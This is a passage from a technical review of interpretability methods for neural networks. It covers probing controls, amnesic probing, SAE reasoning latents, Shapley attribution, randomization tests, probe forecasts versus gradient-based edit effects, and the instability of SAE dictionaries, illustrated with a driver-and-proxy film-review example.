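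Researchers still use control tasks, and some now adapt them to the specific shortcut that worries them. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed when the experimenters patch it in. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main experiments beat this control. These probes also predict the model's behaviour rather than a human label.

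Neither kind of control separates drivers from proxies. A probe on the film-review proxy could be highly selective, because the proxy predicts the output well but wouldn't help predict random labels. If training had produced the proxy, it would also pass the random-network test.

### Removing what a probe finds

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested more directly whether BERT uses the information a probe finds. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, removed the probe's directions from the activations, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they ran the rest of BERT on the altered activations and measured how well it still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

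Before any removal, BERT's accuracy at predicting words was about 94%. All the figures in the table except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of guessing the commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
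| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could find the boundaries of phrases, but removing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal, though six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Removing information about grammatical dependencies caused a huge drop in accuracy, but the drop is less informative than its size suggests. The procedure removed 738 of the 768 directions in this version of BERT, and removing 738 random directions reduced accuracy nearly as much.

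The result for phrase boundaries also depends on the task. In these tests, BERT could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing the phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points.

Correlated features make a drop in accuracy hard to interpret. Suppose an experimenter uses this method to remove exclamation marks from the film-review network. The first probe uses x₂, so the experimenter removes it. But x₁ still predicts exclamation marks with a correlation of 0.95, so the next probe uses x₁ and the experimenter removes that too. The score then collapses, which makes exclamation marks appear to matter.

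Elazar and colleagues check for this kind of unintended damage by restoring the removed property and retraining the last part of the network. The check would not reveal the mistake in this example. Exclamation marks alone account for 90% of the variance in the score, so the retrained network would recover most of its performance. A result is easier to interpret when removing a property causes no drop in performance, as with phrase boundaries, at least if the network has no other way to reach the same answer.

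### Features that detect reasoning

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines a common way of finding SAE latents for reasoning. Researchers compare each latent's activation on step-by-step reasoning with its activation on other text, and treat the latents with the largest differences as reasoning features. This method tests each latent separately, using the source of the text as the label, so it corresponds to the marginal criterion.

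Ma and colleagues studied 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning data, using six models. In each, they ranked the latents by Cohen's d, the difference in mean activation between the two kinds of text divided by the standard deviation, and kept the top 100. In the main experiments, the average d of these candidates was between 0.68 and 1.04. With 1,000 texts of each kind, such differences are about 15 to 23 standard errors from zero, so the latents do distinguish the two kinds of text, and no correction for multiple testing would change that.

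Ma and colleagues tested what the candidate latents respond to by taking the words and short phrases that most activated each one and inserting a few of them into ordinary web text. If a latent tracks reasoning, a stray "wait" or "therefore" should not activate it much. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded, depending on the combination. This range includes small effects and uses each latent's strongest response across several ways of inserting the words. For the 14 combinations in the main experiments, between 23 and 66 of the 100 candidates showed a large effect (d of at least 0.8).

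They then investigated 248 of the latents that had not responded. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guessed what each latent detected and tried to write two kinds of counterexamples in up to ten rounds. The first was text without reasoning that raised the latent's activation above half its maximum on the reasoning samples. The second was a paraphrase of real reasoning that lowered the activation below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 met the study's definition of a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of textbook explanations.

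The definition is strict, since it requires a latent to stay inactive on stock phrases and to keep activating when reasoning is reworded. A thorough search for counterexamples might also find failures in a detector that works well on ordinary text. The result is good evidence against calling these latents reasoning features, but it doesn't show that the models have no internal representation of reasoning. Ma and colleagues note that such a representation could be spread over many latents.

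They also give a reason to expect this failure from an SAE. In their simplified model, reasoning text contains one stable cue, such as the word "wait", and a remainder that varies in many directions because people can express the same reasoning in many ways. The SAE's sparsity penalty shrinks activations and sets small ones to zero. Suppose the cue has size 1, the remainder has a total variance of 1 spread over 100 directions, and the penalty λ is 0.5, which shrinks each activation by 0.25. The cue keeps an activation of 0.75. The remainder has a standard deviation of only 0.1 in each direction, and by their formula at most 1.4% of its variance survives. The latents would then capture the cue, which is only a proxy, and lose the reasoning. Without the reasoning among the latents, even a regression on all of them could lead us to accept the proxy.

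Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering experiment, which is harder to interpret. They added three of the top latents, one at a time, to Gemma-3-12B at twice their maximum activation. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. They call these changes minimal in the abstract, but the first two are large. However, 13.6% is below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so that edit may simply have disrupted the model. The latents can clearly affect the output, but this does not make them reasoning features.

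### Short lists of predictors

A label is the right response for some purposes. A social scientist who wants to know which features of a headline predict clicks may use a network only to turn text into numbers, so how the network would behave doesn't matter. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that SAEs are especially useful for this kind of search for unknown concepts, even if other methods are better for acting on known ones.

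Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, developed a method for this:

1. Train an SAE on numerical representations of the texts.
2. Use a lasso to choose a fixed number of latents, such as 20, that predict the outcome.
3. Ask a language model to describe each chosen latent in words. Each description is a hypothesis, such as "asks a question directly to the reader".
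4. Ask a language model which descriptions apply to each text in a held-out sample, and regress the outcome on all the descriptions together.

The last step evaluates each hypothesis against the others on the list, as the selected-model criterion does. Movva and colleagues chose this measure because it penalizes redundancy. Ordinary p-values are reasonable here because the texts are held out. After a strict correction for 20 tests, 45 of 60 hypotheses were significant across headlines, restaurant reviews and US congressional speeches, compared with 24 for the best of three competing methods.

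The full-model criterion would be a poor fit because an SAE may have several latents for nearly the same idea, and a researcher who needs one readable hypothesis about surprise does not care which of them the lasso picked. Under the selected-model criterion, any one of them is acceptable. The selected hypotheses can still overlap. The significant hypotheses for headlines included "includes a reference to being surprised, shocked, or unprepared" and "mentions a surprising or unexpected action or outcome". Each can add predictive information that the other lacks, as two imperfect proxies for the same driver can.

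Step 4 tests the descriptions rather than the latents, and a description may fit its latent badly. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much this mismatch can change the measured association. They measure association as the difference in average outcome, scaled from 0 to 1, between texts where the latent is active and texts where it is not, or between texts that fit the description and texts that do not. If precision and recall are both 90% and the concept is rare, the description's difference is within about 0.1 of the latent's. Many of the differences for headlines were only 0.1 to 0.2, so a description that looks accurate could still lose most of the association.

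Even if a hypothesis about what makes people click on headlines is statistically significant, writing headlines to fit it may not bring more clicks. The experiment behind the data randomly chose which of an article's headlines each reader saw, but two headlines usually differ in several ways at once. A reference to surprise may predict clicks because it tends to appear with something else that attracts readers.

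Researchers can also control for explanations other than the selected hypotheses. Movva and colleagues generated 100 hypotheses about the speeches in Congress, and 33 were significant. After they controlled for 300 phrases that an earlier study had linked to one party or the other, 28 of the 33 remained significant. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) moves this adjustment into the selection step by searching for latents that predict the outcome beyond the variables the researcher has named. This comparison falls between the two criteria, because it leaves out most of the candidate list but includes the alternatives that the researcher has a reason to rule out.

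## Attribution: features that change a model's output

Attribution methods explain a network's own output, so they avoid one weakness of label-based probes, which can select a feature that the later layers ignore. But when features are correlated, some attribution methods attribute the output to a feature that is only correlated with one the network uses. Running the network on altered inputs or using its gradients can avoid this error, but both approaches have limits.

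### Two Shapley values for one review

Shapley values are among the most widely used scores for input features. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. In a network, the players are the input features, and the winnings are the output for one input minus the average output. The method reveals the features one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the expected output. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders.

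This requires a definition of the expected output when only some features are known. Let f be the network, S the set of known features and x_S their values. Two definitions are common:

Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The conditional version averages over inputs that share the known values. The interventional version fixes the known values and draws the remaining features from their overall distribution, which breaks any correlation between the known and unknown features.

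For a film review with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, the output is still x₁, so it is 1, compared with an average of 0. If the features are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.95, the expected outputs are as follows.

| Known features | Conditional expectation | Interventional expectation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Words of praise, x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Exclamation marks, x₂ | 0.95 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

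With two features there are only two orders, so each Shapley value is the average of two differences:

Conditional: driver ½[(1 − 0) + (1 − 0.95)] = 0.525, proxy ½[(0.95 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0.475

Interventional: driver ½[(1 − 0) + (1 − 0)] = 1, proxy ½[(0 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0

The conditional version gives nearly half the credit to the proxy, exclamation marks, which the network does not use. The proxy's value of 0.475 is the average of its regression coefficients in the selected model {2}, where it is 0.95, and in the full model, where it is 0. The results look stranger for a review with plenty of praise but few exclamation marks, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. The proxy's conditional value is then −0.475 and the driver's is 1.475, which is more than the whole output.

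For a linear model, the interventional value of a feature is its coefficient multiplied by the feature's value minus its mean, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) note in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* This value is zero for every input exactly when the coefficient is zero, so in a linear network it agrees with the full-model criterion. Conditional values can also make drivers look unimportant. If the output is x₁ − 0.95x₂, both features are drivers. For the review with x₁ = x₂ = 1, their interventional values are 1 and −0.95, but their conditional values are only about 0.07 and −0.02.

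### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee, who popularized Shapley values in machine learning in 2017, defined them with conditional expectations. They approximated these with interventional expectations, which are much easier to compute, and other researchers then worked on better approximations. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that this effort was misguided because interventional expectations are the right quantity to use.

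Janzing and colleagues distinguish a feature of the world from the number entered into a program. The program's inputs cause its output, regardless of why praise and exclamation marks occur together in reviews. An experimenter can change one input and leave the others alone, so the others should keep their overall distribution. Janzing and colleagues illustrate the problem with conditional Shapley values using two yes-or-no features that always match. The values give both features the same credit, even though the function uses only one.

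They also ran experiments with linear functions, where interventional values came closer to the known contributions. These experiments are weak evidence because the result follows from the choice of benchmark. The known contribution was the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is exactly the interventional Shapley value of a linear function.

The main objection to interventional values is that they depend on how the model treats unrealistic inputs. To find the expected output when only x₂ = 1 is known, the method pairs that value with random draws of x₁. About one draw in six is below −1, which is more than six standard deviations below the mean of x₁ among real reviews with x₂ = 1. This is harmless when the output is just x₁, but a trained network may behave unpredictably on inputs unlike its training data. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature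 Importance* (2026) raises this objection to recent releases of TreeSHAP, a popular program for models built from decision trees, which use interventional values by default.

Chen and colleagues use two experiments to argue that each version suits a different purpose. They call interventional values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data".

For the first purpose, they trained a model to predict loan defaults. A rejected applicant wants to know what would change the model's decision. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them, one after another, to their averages. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. As with the experiments by Janzing and colleagues, this was predictable, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is the change in output from setting that feature to its average.

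For the other purpose, they used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso to predict the response and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. The ranking based on conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes.

A lasso tends to keep only some of the variables in a correlated group, and it may keep the wrong ones. Suppose a lasso predicts the film-review score as 0.95x₂ and drops x₁. For the review with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the interventional values are 0 for the driver and 0.95 for the proxy, which is accurate about the lasso but misleading about the score. The conditional values are about 0.45 for the driver and 0.50 for the proxy, so the driver gets some credit even though the lasso dropped it. The conditional values do not show which feature is the driver, but a scientist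 using such values to choose genes for further tests would at least have both on the list.

Chen and colleagues also fitted an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated variables, and ranked the genes by interventional values. This worked about as well as using conditional values and took seconds rather than six hours. Conditional values may therefore be more useful for compensating for the variables a sparse model omits than for explaining a model.

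Conditional values can also change when someone adds a candidate feature that the model does not use, a drawback they share with the full-model FDP. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body-mass index, which the model did not contain, to the features being explained, it received conditional credit and the other features received less. In the film-review network, adding x₂ to the list lowers the driver's conditional value from 1 to 0.525. Chen and colleagues suggest that this effect could reveal when a model relies indirectly on a sensitive attribute such as race, though they note that a simple correlation analysis could too.

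Interventional values are faithful to one fitted model, but refitting the model may change them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports a simulation with two correlated features whose true coefficients differed by 0.10. Their ranking was unstable under both versions of TreeSHAP in the study, with flip rates of 48% and 34%. This instability is a serious problem for someone using the model to learn about the world, but it matters less to someone studying a network whose weights are already fixed.

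*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that the conditional and interventional definitions agree only when the features are independent, and recommends that papers state which one they use. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) argues that researchers should benchmark methods against each other only if the methods share a definition of zero importance. Exclamation marks, for example, have zero importance if the test is whether the network's function ever depends on them, but not if the test is whether they correlate with its output. By that paper's standard, the loan and gene experiments do not conflict, because they score the methods on different tasks. For a researcher who plans to edit a network, the relevant test is whether the function depends on the feature.

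### Testing a fixed model with plausible replacements

Shapley values have no built-in threshold for calling a feature important. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020) addressed this in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* by treating the explanation of a fixed model as a multiple-testing problem. This was an early use of the false discovery rate (FDR) in explaining models.

Knockoffs test whether a response is independent of a feature given all the other features. If the response is a neural network's output, this null hypothesis is false for practically every feature, because the output is a fixed function of the inputs and nearly every input has at least a tiny effect on it. An FDR guarantee from running knockoffs directly on the output would therefore mean very little, since almost no selection could count as a false discovery.

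Burns and colleagues instead test whether a feature's actual value produces a higher output than plausible replacements would. Their Interpretability Randomization Test works as follows:

1. Run the network on the original input and record the output, or some other statistic t.
2. Replace the feature with a random draw from a model of what could plausibly appear there, given the rest of the input. Run the network again, and repeat this K times.
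3. Calculate p = (1 + number of replacements with a statistic of at least t) / (K + 1).
4. Repeat for every feature and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the p-values.

A faster version, the One-Shot Feature Test, draws one replacement for each feature. It then applies the knockoff+ threshold to the differences between the original and new statistics.

In the film-review network, replacing exclamation marks never changes the output, so the proxy's p-value is 1 and the test does not select it. But the test can also miss the driver. When x₁ = x₂ = 1, plausible replacements for x₁ have a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.31, so the actual value of 1 is typical and, with many draws, its p-value is about 0.44. If the review had an average number of exclamation marks (x₂ = 0), the replacements would centre on 0 and the p-value would be below 0.001. The test therefore finds the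 driver only when the proxy does not make its value predictable.

Simulations by Burns and colleagues show a similar loss of power. With a target FDR of 20%, the one-sided randomization test on a small neural network found 98% of the important features when the features were independent and 72% when they were correlated. On a model with abrupt thresholds, it found 39% of the important features when they were independent and none when they were correlated. The FDR stayed below the target in nearly every setting and was 21.2% at its highest.

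They then applied the One-Shot Feature Test to an image classifier, using an inpainting model to fill in missing parts of a picture. The test selected 72 of 222 hand-drawn patches in 50 images. In an experiment on film reviews, a version of BERT supplied replacement words, and the test selected about 4% of 95,518 words, including "terrible" and "disappointed".

The formal guarantee does not cover these applications because it requires independent test statistics, and those for patches of the same image are not independent. For several independent images, Burns and colleagues prove a weaker bound, the target FDR multiplied by the largest number of patches in any image. With 222 patches in 50 images, at least one image had five or more patches, so at a target of 20% the bound is at least 100%, which any FDR satisfies. The evidence that the FDR stays near its target comes from the simulations.

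The test also depends on the quality of the replacements. In a photograph of an airship, replacing the airship lowered the probability of the correct class from 0.970 to 0.052, as expected. Replacing a patch of empty sky lowered it to 0.811, and the test also selected the sky. The inpainting model had filled the patch with something unrealistic, so the network was responding to the replacement. The selection is correct in the sense that this edit changed the output, but it does not show that the network had used the sky.

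### Why recorded activations do not determine the effect of an edit

Researchers studying features inside a network often start with recorded activations and edit the network later, if at all. Guo and colleagues examine how well scores computed from those activations predict the effect of an edit.

Their measure of the effect uses the gradient of the network's output F with respect to the activation H. For an edit Δ(H), the first-order effect is

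α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

where the average runs over prompts. They call α the "intervention attribution". It approximates the change in output by assuming that the gradient stays the same throughout the edit. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network per prompt, and the result covers every latent.

A version of the film-review example explains why records alone are not enough. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in every recorded review, and compare these two networks:

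y = x₁  y = x₁ + t(x₁ − x₂)

The two networks give the same output for every recorded review, because x₁ − x₂ is zero in each one. Any correlation, probe coefficient, p-value or knockoff statistic is therefore the same for both. But raising x₂ alone by one unit leaves the output of one network unchanged and changes the output of the other by −t, where t can be any number.

Guo and colleagues' general proof has the same structure. They add to F a linear term that is zero on every record but changes the gradient everywhere.

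The proof treats every function that matches the records as possible, but a researcher with access to the network knows which function it is. The proof therefore limits what can be learned from the records, not from the network itself. The records in the experiments covered so few directions partly because they compared only small groups of prompts with the same task, answer and length. Combining the groups would cover more directions, but between 63% and 82% of a typical combined probe coefficient came from differences between groups, such as different answers, rather than from variation within them.

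### Three reasons why a forecast can fail

Guo and colleagues' three terms, one of which accounted for the whole error in the proxy's forecast, combine to give the error of any linear probe's forecast relative to the first-order effect:

forecast − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

Guo and colleagues give a small example of each term in isolation. The last column of the table adds the average change the edit would actually produce.

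| Example | Only nonzero term | Forecast | First-order effect | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output is the cube of a feature that equals −1 or 1; raise it by 1 | Stein residual | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Two identical features, output equals the second; raise the first by 1 | Omitted-variable term | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output is a quarter of the square of a feature that equals 0 or 2; set it to 0 | Edit-gradient covariance | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

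The Stein residual compares the regression's slope with the network's average gradient. In the cube example, the line through the two recorded points has a slope of 1, but the curve's gradient is 3 at both points. The residual is zero if the output is linear in the activations or if the activations are jointly normal.

The omitted-variable term makes the proxy's forecast false, and the identical features are the extreme case. In Haufe and colleagues' terms, the pattern for this probe is (1, 1) and the edit is (1, 0).

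The edit-gradient covariance arises when the size of the edit varies between prompts. It is zero for steering, which adds the same amount every time. Ablation removes whatever activation is present, so the edit is larger on some prompts than on others. In the ablation example, the edit is largest on the prompts where the output is most sensitive to the feature, and a forecast based on the average edit doesn't account for this.

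The same example also shows a weakness in using the first-order effect as the standard. Setting the feature to 0 lowers the output by 0 or 1, so the average change is −0.5, which matches the probe's prediction. The first-order effect is twice as large because it ignores how the gradient shrinks as the feature moves toward 0. The identity measures how far a probe is from a gradient calculation, and only editing the feature and measuring the output can show whether that calculation is accurate.

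### Experiments on four language models

Guo and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model. The prompts came from eleven tasks with short answers, such as naming a country's capital or adding two numbers. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer, measured in standard deviations within each task. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on 1,755 others.

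They selected the latents with FDFI, an importance method that accounts for correlation, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a target FDR of 5%. FDFI converts the latents into uncorrelated combinations, measures the importance of each combination and then divides that importance among the latents. In the film-review example, this gives the driver about 0.55 and the proxy about 0.45, close to the conditional Shapley values. Because a proxy's importance is not zero, selecting it counts as a true discovery, so the 5% target does not limit how many proxies are selected.

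The table gives the main results. A pair is one selected latent on one task.

| Model | Pairs | Median size of first-order effect, as a share of the probe coefficient | Ablation sign correct, gradient | Ablation sign correct, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

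The middle column is for steering by one unit at the last position of the prompt. When the probe coefficient implies a change of 1, the first-order effect is typically only about 0.03 to 0.05. The Stein residual and the omitted-variable term both had median sizes of roughly 40% to 90% of the coefficient, so this gap comes from the curvature of the network's response as well as from correlation between features.

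A noisy probe coefficient could also make the ratio look small. Guo and colleagues checked this by simulating the case where each true coefficient equalled the first-order effect and only the estimates were noisy. The median simulated ratio was about 7% to 23%, depending on the model, and none of the 20,000 simulations for each model gave a ratio as low as the observed one.

The evidence that probes also get the direction of steering wrong is weaker. The coefficient and the first-order effect had opposite signs for 22% to 36% of pairs, but noise alone would have produced even more disagreement. Among the 141 pairs where both were clearly different from zero, 27 (about 19%) had opposite signs.

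Guo and colleagues tested the predictions against real ablations, setting one latent at a time to zero at every position except the first. The gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in more than 90% of cases. The correlation between the predicted and real sizes of the changes was above 0.9 for GPT-2 and Llama but about 0.6 for the two Gemma models.

The probe's accuracy of 17% to 35% is below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. The probe uses only the last position of the prompt, while the ablation affects all but one position. If a latent is never active at the last position, the probe predicts no change, which Guo and colleagues count as an incorrect sign. This happened for about 30% to 37% of the selected pairs in three of the models. The low scores therefore reflect the probe's restriction to the last position as well as the gap between association and effect.

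A probe that averages over positions is a fairer comparison. Its forecasts are almost never exactly zero, but they still overstate the first-order effect, which was typically 6% to 30% of the forecast. The forecasts had the wrong sign for 16% to 54% of pairs, depending on the model and the kind of average.

### Large edits and sets of latents

The first-order effect was almost perfectly accurate for small steering edits. This is expected because a gradient essentially measures the response to a very small edit. These edits typically changed the probability of the answer by less than a tenth of a percent, much less than most people who steer a model would want.

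The effects of larger edits are harder to predict. When the edit was as large as the latent's maximum recorded activation, the first-order effect was off by more than half its own size for 4% to 24% of the latents that FDFI selected. When the edit was five times larger, the first-order effect was off by that much for 65% to 74% of these latents. It was still more accurate than the probe coefficient in at least 95% of cases, but the coefficient is so often wrong by a factor of 20 or more that this is a low standard.

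A ceiling on the film-review score would cause this kind of failure. Suppose the score rises with x₁ only until x₁ reaches 1, and a review has x₁ = 3. The gradient is zero, so the first-order estimate of any edit's effect is zero, but ablating x₁ lowers the score by 1. Raskutti and colleagues therefore treat the claim that the gradient is zero at one input as much weaker than the claim that the function never depends on the feature.

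The size of the edit also affects which latent looks most important. Guo and colleagues compared rankings in 28 combinations of model and task. For edits of one standard deviation, the latent with the largest first-order effect also had the largest real response in all 28 combinations. The two matched in 16 combinations for edits as large as the maximum activation, and in 5 for edits five times larger, where choosing at random would have matched in about 3. The FDFI ranking picked the latent with the largest real response in 2 to 4 combinations at each of these sizes. Researchers planning large edits should therefore test them directly.

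Guo and colleagues also compared ways of choosing a set of up to ten latents to ablate together. In one method, they chose the set with the largest combined first-order effect on some prompts, then ablated it on others. In all 28 combinations, ablating this set changed the output more than ablating sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or the probe coefficient. The effect-based sets also did better than the FDFI sets in 23 of the 28 combinations, but on Gemma-2-2B their average effect was 0.21 standard deviations smaller. When the analysis allowed for variation between tasks, the interval for the overall advantage over FDFI ran from −0.18 to 1.44, so the data do not establish that either method is better.

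This test favours effect-based selection because it scores each set by the quantity that method tries to maximize. A large change in the log-probability may also not be the change a researcher wants. Someone trying to correct a wrong answer would need to know the direction of the change and whether the edit damages anything else.

Adding up the effects of single latents can even give the wrong direction for their combined effect. For the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is", the first-order effects of ablating ten latents in Gemma-2-9B added up to a predicted rise of 0.32 standard deviations in the log-probability of "Italian". When Guo and colleagues ablated all ten together, it fell by 0.07 standard deviations, even though the prediction was close for the one latent they also ablated alone.

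## Features learned from the network are not a fixed list of predictors

Unlike genes, which exist whether or not anyone measures them, an SAE's latents are created by training. Retraining the SAE or making it wider gives a different list of candidates for the same network, and under the full-model criterion the result for each latent depends on the whole list. In other ways a network is easier to study than a population of patients, because an experimenter can run it on millions of inputs and edit its features.

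### Latents that change with the training run

An SAE's latents together form its dictionary. Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They matched the latents of two SAEs one to one, and called a latent shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its counterpart. A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle.

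Two SAEs for Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents each, shared only 42% of them. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. Across nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of an average SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its nearest match in another SAE pointed in an almost unrelated direction. A clear description of a latent is therefore weak evidence that another training run would find it.

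Other studies report more agreement. Song, Muhamed and colleagues studied several designs, including TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest activations for each input (*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). Leask, Bussmann and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs that instead penalize total activity (*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, 2025).

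| Study | Model | Latents per SAE | Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 | Several sizes, compared at equal size | Share with a similar decoder direction in the other SAE | 94% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Average share of other runs with a similar decoder direction | About 75% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Average cosine similarity of matched latents | About 0.80 |
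| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Share with a similar encoder and decoder direction | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | Share with a similar encoder and decoder direction | 30% |

These results are compatible, because the studies used different measures and different SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as SAEs get wider, and that TopK SAEs agree less than SAEs with an activity penalty. Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement, so their 0.80 is closer to the best achievable agreement than to typical agreement. It is also an average over latents whose similarity varied widely, from 0.51 for those active least often to 0.96 for those active most often.

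There is less evidence on changes to the training data, which Song and colleagues did not test. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust across two seeds, and changing the seed also changed the training samples. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which examines the amount of data, warns that an SAE can function well without reproducible latents.

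Gerasimov and colleagues studied the latents that rarely reappear from run to run. Together, these latents covered much the same subspace (a set of directions and their combinations) in each run, even though individual latents almost never matched. Different runs seem to divide the same region of activation space in different ways.

The film-review network shows how this affects the criteria. Suppose one SAE has the driver x₁ and the proxy x₂ as latents, and another has half their sum and half their difference:

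a = (x₁ + x₂)/2  b = (x₁ − x₂)/2

The output is x₁, which equals a + b. In the first dictionary the coefficients are 1 and 0, so selecting both latents gives an FDP of 1/2. In the second they are 1 and 1, so selecting both gives an FDP of 0. The FVP changes in the same way, because the selected latents are themselves different. Only a claim about the pair, that something in this plane affects the output, is true in both dictionaries. (Real latents cannot be negative, which rules out some rearrangements of this kind.)

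The latents that change between runs may matter less than the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from the SAE's reconstruction and let GPT-2 continue from what remained. Removing unstable latents harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for how rarely those are active. But this is an average over ordinary text. An unstable latent was active on only about 0.18% of tokens, so it could still have a large effect on the few inputs a researcher cares about.

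Some of the instability is avoidable. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from latents that had recurred across runs, with little or no loss of reconstruction quality. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that a different training method produces more consistent dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, and *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) tests a penalty on the SAE's weights.

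Separate training runs can recover the true features accurately and still disagree with each other. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 true features. The SAEs matched the true features with a similarity of 0.95 but matched each other at only 0.77, because several latents could represent one feature and each run learned different ones. Runs can also agree with each other and be inaccurate, if they learn the same distorted latent.

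### Wider dictionaries

Leask and colleagues compared two GPT-2 SAEs, with 768 and 1,536 latents. In the larger SAE, 657 latents, or 43%, had no close match in the smaller one. Lin and Liu summarize the finding as about a third, which is too low for this pair. Any such figure depends on how similar two latents must be to count as a match.

Adding all the unmatched latents to the smaller SAE reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so they carried information it lacked. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. If GPT-2 used that feature in some task, a regression on the smaller dictionary would be missing a driver.

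A wider SAE can also combine features that a narrower one represents separately. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. A small SAE might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, so a blue square activates two. A larger SAE might have nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training rewards sparsity, so it favours the nine combined latents. If an output depends only on whether a shape is blue, one latent drives it in the small SAE and three drive it in the larger one.

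They found signs of this in GPT-2 by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts, including ones for scientists, famous people and Germany. This makes discoveries difficult to count, because the number of latents that represent one fact about the network depends on the SAE width that researchers choose.

### Absorption and hedging

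Correlation between features can distort the latents an SAE learns. Feature absorption happens when one feature always occurs with another, as text about New York is always about an American city. For such text, an SAE could activate both a general latent for American cities and a specific one for New York. Activating only the New York latent, with the general direction included in its decoder, is sparser. The general latent then responds to most American cities but not to New York.

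Let p be 1 for any American city and c be 1 for New York, and suppose the network's output is p. If the latents are p and c, their coefficients are 1 and 0, so the New York latent is a false selection under the full-model criterion. After absorption, the general latent equals p − c and the specific one equals c. The output is now their sum, so both coefficients are 1 and the New York latent is a correct selection. Ablating it on a sentence about New York would lower the output, because the edit also removes the general direction. But a reader who knows the latent as "New York" would wrongly conclude that the network's output depends on whether the city is New York.

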